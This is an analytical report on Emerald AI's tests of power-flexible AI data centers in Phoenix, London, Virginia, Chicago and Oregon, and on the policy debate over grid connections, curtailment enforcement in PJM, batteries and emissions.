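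The labels matter at least as much as the software. Colangelo and colleagues used four mixes of jobs, each on 32 servers with eight chips apiece. If power falls in proportion to speed, and the limits apply to the three hours of the event itself, one can work out the largest cut that the labels permit:

| Mix of jobs | Flex 3 servers | Flex 2 servers | Flex 1 servers | Flex 0 servers | Largest cut |
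|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 20 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, none of the inference flexible | 14 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 25% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, all of the inference flexible | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 35% |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 20 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 38% |

In the second row, for example, half the power of 14 servers plus a quarter of the power of 4 equals the power of 8 servers, or 25 percent of the total for 32. This estimate is cautious, because capping a chip usually reduces its speed by a smaller percentage than its power, and the limits apply to an average over a longer period. But if customers labeled three-quarters of their servers Flex 0, slowing the rest by half would save only 12.5 percent. In Phoenix the researchers chose the labels with advice from industry partners, so the test could not show how much slowdown paying customers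 would accept or what discount they would want.

Ten of the paper's fifteen authors worked for Emerald, and the others came from NVIDIA, the Salt River Project and EPRI. The researchers measured the chips' power with NVIDIA's own monitoring tool, so the figures leave out cooling and other equipment. A version of the paper passed peer review and appeared in *Nature Energy* in 2026 as "AI data centres as grid-interactive assets". Sivaram called the journal "Nature" on MCJ, and a note in the Volts transcript incorrectly gives it as *npj Climate Action*.

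### London, December 2025

The London test was harder. Emerald controlled 96 newer NVIDIA chips at a data center of the cloud company Nebius, in a cluster that drew about 130 kilowatts. A scheduler picked jobs at random and started one whenever chips became free, so Conductor had no advance information about them. National Grid and EPRI chose the size and timing of the power reductions and sent their requests, sometimes without warning, through a portal Emerald had built. Emerald checked the figures from NVIDIA's tool against readings from the power meters on Nebius's server racks, which also measure the power used by processors, storage and network equipment.

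*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, reports that the cluster received 22 requests over the five days, containing more than 200 separate power targets, and met them all. One request re-enacted an afternoon in August 2019 when Britain lost a wind farm and a gas plant within seconds and about 1.1 million customers lost power. The cluster cut its draw by 30 percent within 40 seconds. In another surprise test, it cut 40 percent in about a minute. It also held a 10 percent reduction for more than ten hours. The most important jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal performance, while lower-priority jobs were delayed.

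Some later accounts make the test sound larger by counting the 200 targets within its 22 events as separate events. Sivaram spoke on Volts of "over 200 grid events", and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a review from October 2026, gives the same number.

Thirteen of the report's nineteen authors were Emerald employees, and the rest worked for its partners. *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, EPRI's own summary from May 2026, confirms the main figures but calls the demonstration "small-scale" and adds that Nebius had taken the cluster out of active production for it. The jobs were realistic, but no customer was waiting for the results. They were also limited to training and batch inference, which can be delayed, so the London demonstration did not test a service that has to answer people immediately.

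### Virginia, Illinois and Oregon

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to move that kind of service between two Oracle data centers, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. Each had 80 NVIDIA H100 chips running the same language model. During a winter peak in Virginia, the team limited every chip in Ashburn to 375 watts for three hours. Software that distributes incoming requests detected the slower responses and sent more work to Chicago.

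About 10 percent of the traffic moved. The average wait for the first word of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds in Ashburn, which a person would hardly notice. In Chicago it jumped briefly until the system had brought more chips into use. Power there rose by 3.1 kilowatts, about 5 percent of what the cluster could draw. Williams and colleagues, most of them at Emerald, described the requests as "live inference traffic", but a benchmarking tool had generated them. The method also needs spare chips at the site receiving the work, in this case Chicago.

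The next test took place in Hillsboro, Oregon, where Portland General Electric sent the requests. In a March 2026 press release, Emerald AI reported a 20 percent cut for freezing rain and a response that lasted 24 hours. It also reported cuts of at least 25 percent for six hours or more on three days in a row, in a scenario modeled on the heat wave of June 2021. Conductor also responded to real electricity prices from California.

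Emerald published a separate report on what went wrong, which David Roberts, the host of Volts, went through with Sivaram. The cluster was small, about 250 kilowatts by Roberts's recollection, yet Conductor could not reach, measure or control some of the servers. It has to count such servers as drawing full power. Suppose 100 servers draw 10 kilowatts each and must come down from 1,000 kilowatts to 750. If 20 stop responding, Conductor has to allow 200 kilowatts for them and cut the other 80 from 800 kilowatts to 550, a reduction of 31 percent instead of 25. The control network also became congested when Conductor sent instructions to many servers at once.

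Roberts also pointed out a gap in the evidence from Hillsboro, Oregon. NVIDIA had attested that the jobs there performed acceptably, but Emerald acknowledged in a white paper that nobody had measured the changes in speed, delay and completion time. Sivaram answered with measurements from London and the Oracle sites. These are evidence that Conductor can protect important jobs, but they come from different clusters and do not show how much performance changed in Hillsboro.

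### Commercial deployments and the Manassas site

Sivaram told Volts in 2026 that Emerald had finished with demonstrations and was now controlling a whole data center of several megawatts. When the utility made its first request, the data center reduced its power as planned but briefly went back above the limit partway through. Emerald found and fixed the problem, he said, and later ran a 24-hour event at the same site. His is the only account of the overshoot, and he did not say how large it was or how long it lasted. Those details would determine whether the event counted as a success under a contract that penalizes any breach.

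Emerald also runs a program for Silicon Valley Power, the city utility of Santa Clara, California. According to World Economic Forum (2026), the program lets the utility offer more power to data centers that it could not otherwise have served. That result would be more valuable evidence than another demonstration, because it concerns the larger connections Emerald is selling, but the article does not give the number of megawatts.

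The largest project is Aurora, a 96-megawatt data center in Manassas that Emerald is developing with NVIDIA and the property company Digital Realty. EPRI and PJM, which operates the regional grid, are helping with the tests. The partners planned to open the center in 2026. In August, SiliconANGLE still expected it to open "later this year", and the October review described it as "intended to validate" flexibility at the scale of a full campus. It had apparently not yet validated this by October, and whether the center has opened since then is unconfirmed.

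A site of that size adds the problem of cooling, which the early tests avoided. Sivaram told Latitude Media that computing used about two-thirds of the power in older data centers and uses 80 to 90 percent in the newest. If the share is 80 percent and the cooling keeps running as before, a 25 percent cut in computing power lowers the building's total draw by only 20 percent. Cooler chips should eventually need less cooling, but Conductor would have to coordinate computing and cooling across thousands of chips. Emerald and its partners named this as the main new difficulty at Aurora but expected the same basic method to work.

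## Sivaram's case on AI and electricity, and the objections, 2025 to 2026

Sivaram expects AI to need electricity on a scale power companies have never had to supply. He told MCJ in February 2026 that he does not consider AI "a normal technology" and that it will probably use more energy than everything else combined. On Volts he called himself a "deep AI maximalist" and said he thinks AI will transform the world for the better.

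He had been more cautious in late 2024. In the CFR podcast episode *The Dirty Energy Powering AI*, he said that AI hardly mattered yet for global emissions. He expected heavy industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning to all add more demand than AI until 2030, but he worried about the decades after that. He listed four ways to supply data centers with clean power: new kinds of power plants, private off-grid systems, more transmission lines and flexible data centers. He found flexibility "most exciting".

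Sivaram also sees AI as a contest with China. He thinks China has plenty of power but too few advanced chips, while the United States has the chips but cannot connect them to the grid fast enough. He told MCJ that China will have 400 gigawatts of spare power for AI by 2030. On Volts he also raised a security risk from software like his own company's, which links the power grid to AI data centers. An intruder might use it to disrupt both. Sivaram did not discuss AI alignment, catastrophic risk from AI or the regulation of models in that CFR episode, or in his 2026 interviews with MCJ, Volts and Latitude Media.

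### Why a flexible data center could connect sooner

Sivaram says American grids run at only about half their capacity on average. A 200-megawatt data center in Phoenix might still wait seven years for new equipment, because the utility cannot be sure of serving it when demand peaks on the hottest afternoon of the summer. If the data center agrees to use less power on such afternoons, it could use the existing lines for the rest of the year.

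Other customers might benefit too. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its lines and plants, however much electricity it sells. If it sells 10 million megawatt-hours, each one carries $100 of that cost. If a flexible data center buys another million megawatt-hours and the utility builds nothing for it, the share falls to about $91. If the data center is inflexible and needs new equipment costing $150 million a year, the share rises to about $105. In his *Fortune* article *Data centers can be good citizens*, Sivaram (2026) cited an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that using the grid 10 percent more lowers rates by about 3.4 percent. The drop is smaller than in the example, which makes sense because bills also cover fuel.

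Sivaram has been less consistent about whether data centers caused past increases in energy bills. He told MCJ that household energy bills in Columbus, Ohio, rose by $240 in 2025, largely because of data centers. A few months later he told Latitude Media that data centers may not have driven past increases at all, and that rates had risen more slowly in some places where data centers grew quickly. His argument depends only on the claim that data centers will raise bills in future if they add to peak demand.

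### The 100-gigawatt estimate

Sivaram often says that flexibility could make room for 100 gigawatts of data centers on the existing grid. The number comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They took records of hourly demand from 22 large American power systems and added a constant new load to each. Whenever the total would have passed the seasonal peak that the system already serves, the new load had to shrink. They then calculated how much load would fit for a given amount of curtailment:

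| Share of its yearly energy the new load gives up | New load that fits |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts |

People usually quote the middle row. The calculation assumes existing plants can produce the extra power in every other hour, and it leaves out the limits of individual transmission lines. Sivaram went further on MCJ, saying the country could add 100 gigawatts "without building a single new generator or power line", although he added that some improvements would be needed. The study cannot support his claim about power lines, because a region can have spare power plants and still lack a line to the data center.

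A share of energy is also easy to confuse with a share of time. Suppose a data center cuts its power by 25 percent for 200 hours a year. It gives up as much energy as if it had shut down completely for 50 hours, or about 0.6 percent of the year's total. But it is restricted for 200 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 2.3 percent. The paper on Emerald's Phoenix test confuses the two when it describes the cuts as needed "far less than 1% of the time". Sivaram was closer on MCJ, where he said data centers could run undisturbed for 98 or 99 percent of the year.

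The depth of the cuts is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a grid can serve 1,000 megawatts and reaches that limit for one hour each August. A new 100-megawatt data center that cuts its power by 25 percent still adds 75 megawatts of demand in that hour. To stay under the old peak, as the Duke calculation requires, it would have to stop drawing from the grid and either switch to batteries or generators or shut down. A 25 percent cut is enough only where the grid has some spare capacity even at its peak.

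Slowing the computing is therefore better suited to expanding an existing site. In one of Sivaram's examples, a data center grows from 50 to 75 megawatts, and a one-third cut brings its power use back to 50. In another, a data center grows from 200 to 230 megawatts and needs a cut of only 13 percent. He cited a March 2026 paper, co-written by Emerald's chief scientist, Ayse Coskun, that found 18 to 55 percent flexibility across a range of AI jobs. Neither expansion needs a cut above that range, but a completely new site on a full grid would.

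### The case against leaving the grid

Some developers have stopped waiting for utilities and are building their own gas plants. Sivaram accepts this as "bridge power", a temporary supply until the grid connection arrives, but argues against staying off the grid permanently. A private system needs its own backup equipment, while a public grid can share backup among millions of customers. Developers also compete with utilities for turbines and transformers, which raises prices for everyone. On MCJ he predicted a political fight if technology companies abandon the public system, and guessed that about 10 percent of new AI capacity over the next decade will be off the grid or in space.

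He also argues that utilities would lose their best new customers. On Volts he warned of a "death spiral", in which customers leave, the rest pay more, and more of them leave. This spiral starts when existing customers disconnect. If a new data center never joins the grid, households miss a possible saving, but their share of existing costs does not rise. The competition for turbines is the stronger objection, since it can raise bills even where no data center has connected.

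Sivaram told MCJ that Emerald would do "just fine" whether or not data centers left the grid, because a site with its own small power system has even more need to match its computing to its supply.

### The alliance and the rules it wants

On September 16, 2026, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched the AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA). It started with 18 members, including the AI company Anthropic, the utility National Grid and the power producers AES and NRG. Sivaram wrote in *Fortune* that the alliance would lobby in Washington and state capitals for faster and larger grid connections for data centers that commit to flexibility.

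NVIDIA's Parker (2026) wrote in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* that AEMA wants grid operators to settle a data center's duties before it connects, including how far it must cut its power use and how it should respond in an emergency. AEMA also wants common technical standards, quicker approval for customers whose promises can be checked, and connection charges that reflect any upgrades a flexible site avoids. Parker did not propose a penalty for data centers that fail to cut their power use, or say who should pay for replacement power.

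Emerald AI sells software that makes a data center's electricity use flexible, and these policies would reward that flexibility. The more a faster grid connection depends on flexibility, the more a data center will pay for that software. NVIDIA, an investor in Emerald, can also sell more chips if data centers connect sooner. But AEMA says it is neutral about technology, so a data center that used only batteries could qualify without buying anything from Emerald. The commercial interest is a reason to check the alliance's numbers, but it does not make the argument about peak demand wrong.

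Sivaram's article cites three sets of rules. The most important comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between states. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or change them. One of the five subjects they had to address was new transmission services for flexible customers. Sivaram wrote that FERC had directed the operators to make room for such customers in return for faster connections. This overstates the orders, which did not change any operator's rules or prescribe new ones, as the law firm Foley explained in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. But *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators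 failed to act.

All six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid from northern Illinois to the mid-Atlantic coast, proposed to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review. Others focused on flexible demand or on customers who bring their own power supply, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). FERC must approve the proposals before they take effect.

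In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT was still finalizing its rules in September. As Sivaram described them on Volts, a data center could connect early if it let ERCOT control its demand much as it controls a power plant's output. The data center would name a price at which it was willing to cut back, for example $2,000 per megawatt-hour, and would have to do so when the market reached that price. The remaining example, Silicon Valley Power's program in Santa Clara, has already started. Sivaram calls it the first American program to offer connections of this kind.

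### "Regulatory fiction"

The best-known criticism of flexible data centers came from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for unfair prices. Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction* attributes the phrase "regulatory fiction" to the company's November 2025 report. The company worried mainly about what would happen if data centers promised to use less power and then did not.

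The monitor considered 20 gigawatts of new data centers in PJM. If all of them took part in demand response, other customers would still pay an extra $396 million a year. If one-tenth did not, the extra cost would rise to $5.48 billion. The increase is so large because PJM buys capacity, or promises from power plants to be available when needed, in an auction that pays every successful plant the same price. If a region buys 100,000 megawatts and a shortage of 2,000 raises the price by $50,000 per megawatt, the region pays an extra $5 billion, although only 2 percent of the capacity was missing. The monitor's higher figure depends on the shortage being bad enough to raise the price this sharply.

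PJM is already short of capacity. Monitoring Analytics reported in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that the auction for 2027 and 2028 fell about 6,500 megawatts short of its reliability target. It calculated that existing and expected data centers had added $23.1 billion to the cost of three auctions. The shortage also affects how often data centers would have to cut back. In an October 2025 memo, Monitoring Analytics (2025) argued that data centers would have to accept interruption whenever customers who had paid for capacity needed the power. That could be far more than 200 hours in a bad year.

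In Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025), the monitor also told FERC that PJM had neither the authority nor the capability to enforce curtailment. It asked FERC to confirm that PJM could make data centers wait until there was enough power for them. FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026, according to the consumer group Public Citizen.

Sivaram largely accepts the point about enforcement. He said on Volts that demand response had not performed very well, and that if a data center gets a better connection by promising flexibility, the promise has to be legally and technically binding. A contract could impose fines, or take the connection away after two or three failures. The utility could also install a breaker and disconnect the site. A breaker addresses the monitor's worry better than any software, because it works even if the software fails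 or the customer changes its mind. Emerald's job would then be to protect the customer's computing by making sure the utility never has to use the breaker.

Arushi Sharma Frank, an adviser to Emerald, told Latitude Media that PJM cannot yet send precise commands to a single data center, as ERCOT can. Frank called the monitor's report "a hard indictment of the status quo" and thought the criticism was appropriate. The monitor would prefer data centers to bring their own new power plants, but in its March 2026 report it would also let them connect if they agreed to be cut off before other customers, without payment. Since the main reward Sivaram proposes for flexibility is the connection itself, he could accept those terms without giving up much of his argument. The remaining dispute would mostly be about how many hours of interruption a data center must accept.

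It is not clear who could impose such terms in PJM. PJM had proposed to curtail large customers that did not bring matching new power plants. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Binding cuts may therefore have to come through contracts with local utilities, under state rules. Sivaram would rather offer flexibility as a choice than require it, though he predicted on Volts that by 2030 nobody will be able to add a gigawatt of data centers to the American grid without flexibility.

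### Batteries, idle chips and inference

David Roberts, the host of Volts, asked why a data center should slow its computing when it could switch to a battery. Sivaram replied that batteries become too expensive for long events. Cutting 25 megawatts for two hours takes a 50-megawatt-hour battery, which would cost $12.5 million at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour. A 24-hour event would take 600 megawatt-hours and cost $150 million. Roberts pointed out that most events will probably last two hours or less. But a utility planning for the failure of a substation will care about the longest event rather than the average one.

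Sivaram's own figures make the battery look more affordable than he suggests. He told Latitude Media that expanding a site from 200 to 230 megawatts a year early would create billions of dollars of value. A company with that much to gain might gladly spend $150 million on a battery to avoid ever disrupting its customers' jobs. Emerald's software could still save part of that money. Shayle Kann, who interviewed Sivaram for Latitude Media and whose firm had just led an investment in Emerald, proposed starting with the cheapest option, slowing jobs that nobody needs urgently, before turning to batteries and generators. Kann also noted that a battery has to recharge. If the data center already uses its whole grid connection, it must either slow down to free up power for charging or get a bigger connection.

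Flexibility can be worthwhile despite the cost of idle chips if it gets a site power it would otherwise have to wait for. If idle chips cost a hundred times as much as the electricity saved, as Sivaram says, then saving a megawatt-hour of power worth $50 means losing $5,000 of computing. A site that cuts 25 megawatts for 200 hours a year would save $250,000 of electricity and lose $25 million of computing, so no sensible operator would do it just to lower the power bill. But if the site gets those 25 megawatts only by agreeing to the cuts, it can use them for the other 8,560 hours of the year. At the same rate, that computing is worth about $1.07 billion, before the cost of the chips. The alternative is to wait for power and earn nothing in the meantime. The argument is convincing as long as the wait is long and chips are scarce, and it weakens if utilities build faster.

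Kann guessed that most people would see the computing side as the main obstacle, but Sivaram blamed the utilities, which usually sell only one kind of service, power at all times. AI companies already sell several kinds of service. Google, for example, charges different prices for immediate answers and answers that can wait.

Roberts also asked whether flexibility will shrink as the industry moves from training models to running them, since users expect quick answers. Sivaram thinks the division is too simple, because some inference can wait for hours, such as a laboratory's request for a large batch of protein models. Work that cannot wait can often be moved elsewhere, as in Emerald's test between Virginia and Chicago. Moving work can help when a line in Virginia is crowded, but it is a weaker answer to the market monitor's objection because Chicago is also in PJM. If PJM as a whole is short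 of power plants, moving work between the two cities hardly helps.

### Emissions

Roberts questioned Sivaram's belief that flexible data centers will help wind and solar power, objecting that technology companies are mostly turning to gas. They also discussed a new study that, as Sivaram described it, found data centers would be bad for the climate mainly because AI helps companies extract more oil and gas. Sivaram said the study did not assume that data centers would become flexible. That does not answer its main point, since an oil company can use AI to find more oil whether or not the data center cuts its power use on hot afternoons.

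In *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (2025), Christopher Knittel and other MIT economists modeled Texas, the mid-Atlantic states and the West. They found that flexibility lowered the cost of the power system in every case but could raise or lower emissions. When a data center moves a megawatt-hour of work away from the peak, a gas plant might emit half a ton less carbon dioxide. Total emissions fall if surplus wind power runs the job later, but rise if a coal plant does, because it might emit a full ton. Flexibility is therefore more likely to reduce emissions where there is already a lot of wind and solar power.

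The 100-gigawatt claim makes this harder for Sivaram. That much new load, running nearly all year, would use about 870 terawatt-hours, roughly a fifth of current American consumption. Wind, solar and nuclear plants already run most of the time they can, so much of the spare capacity on today's grid is in gas and coal plants. If data centers connect without any new power plants, as he says they could, the gas and coal plants would have to run more.
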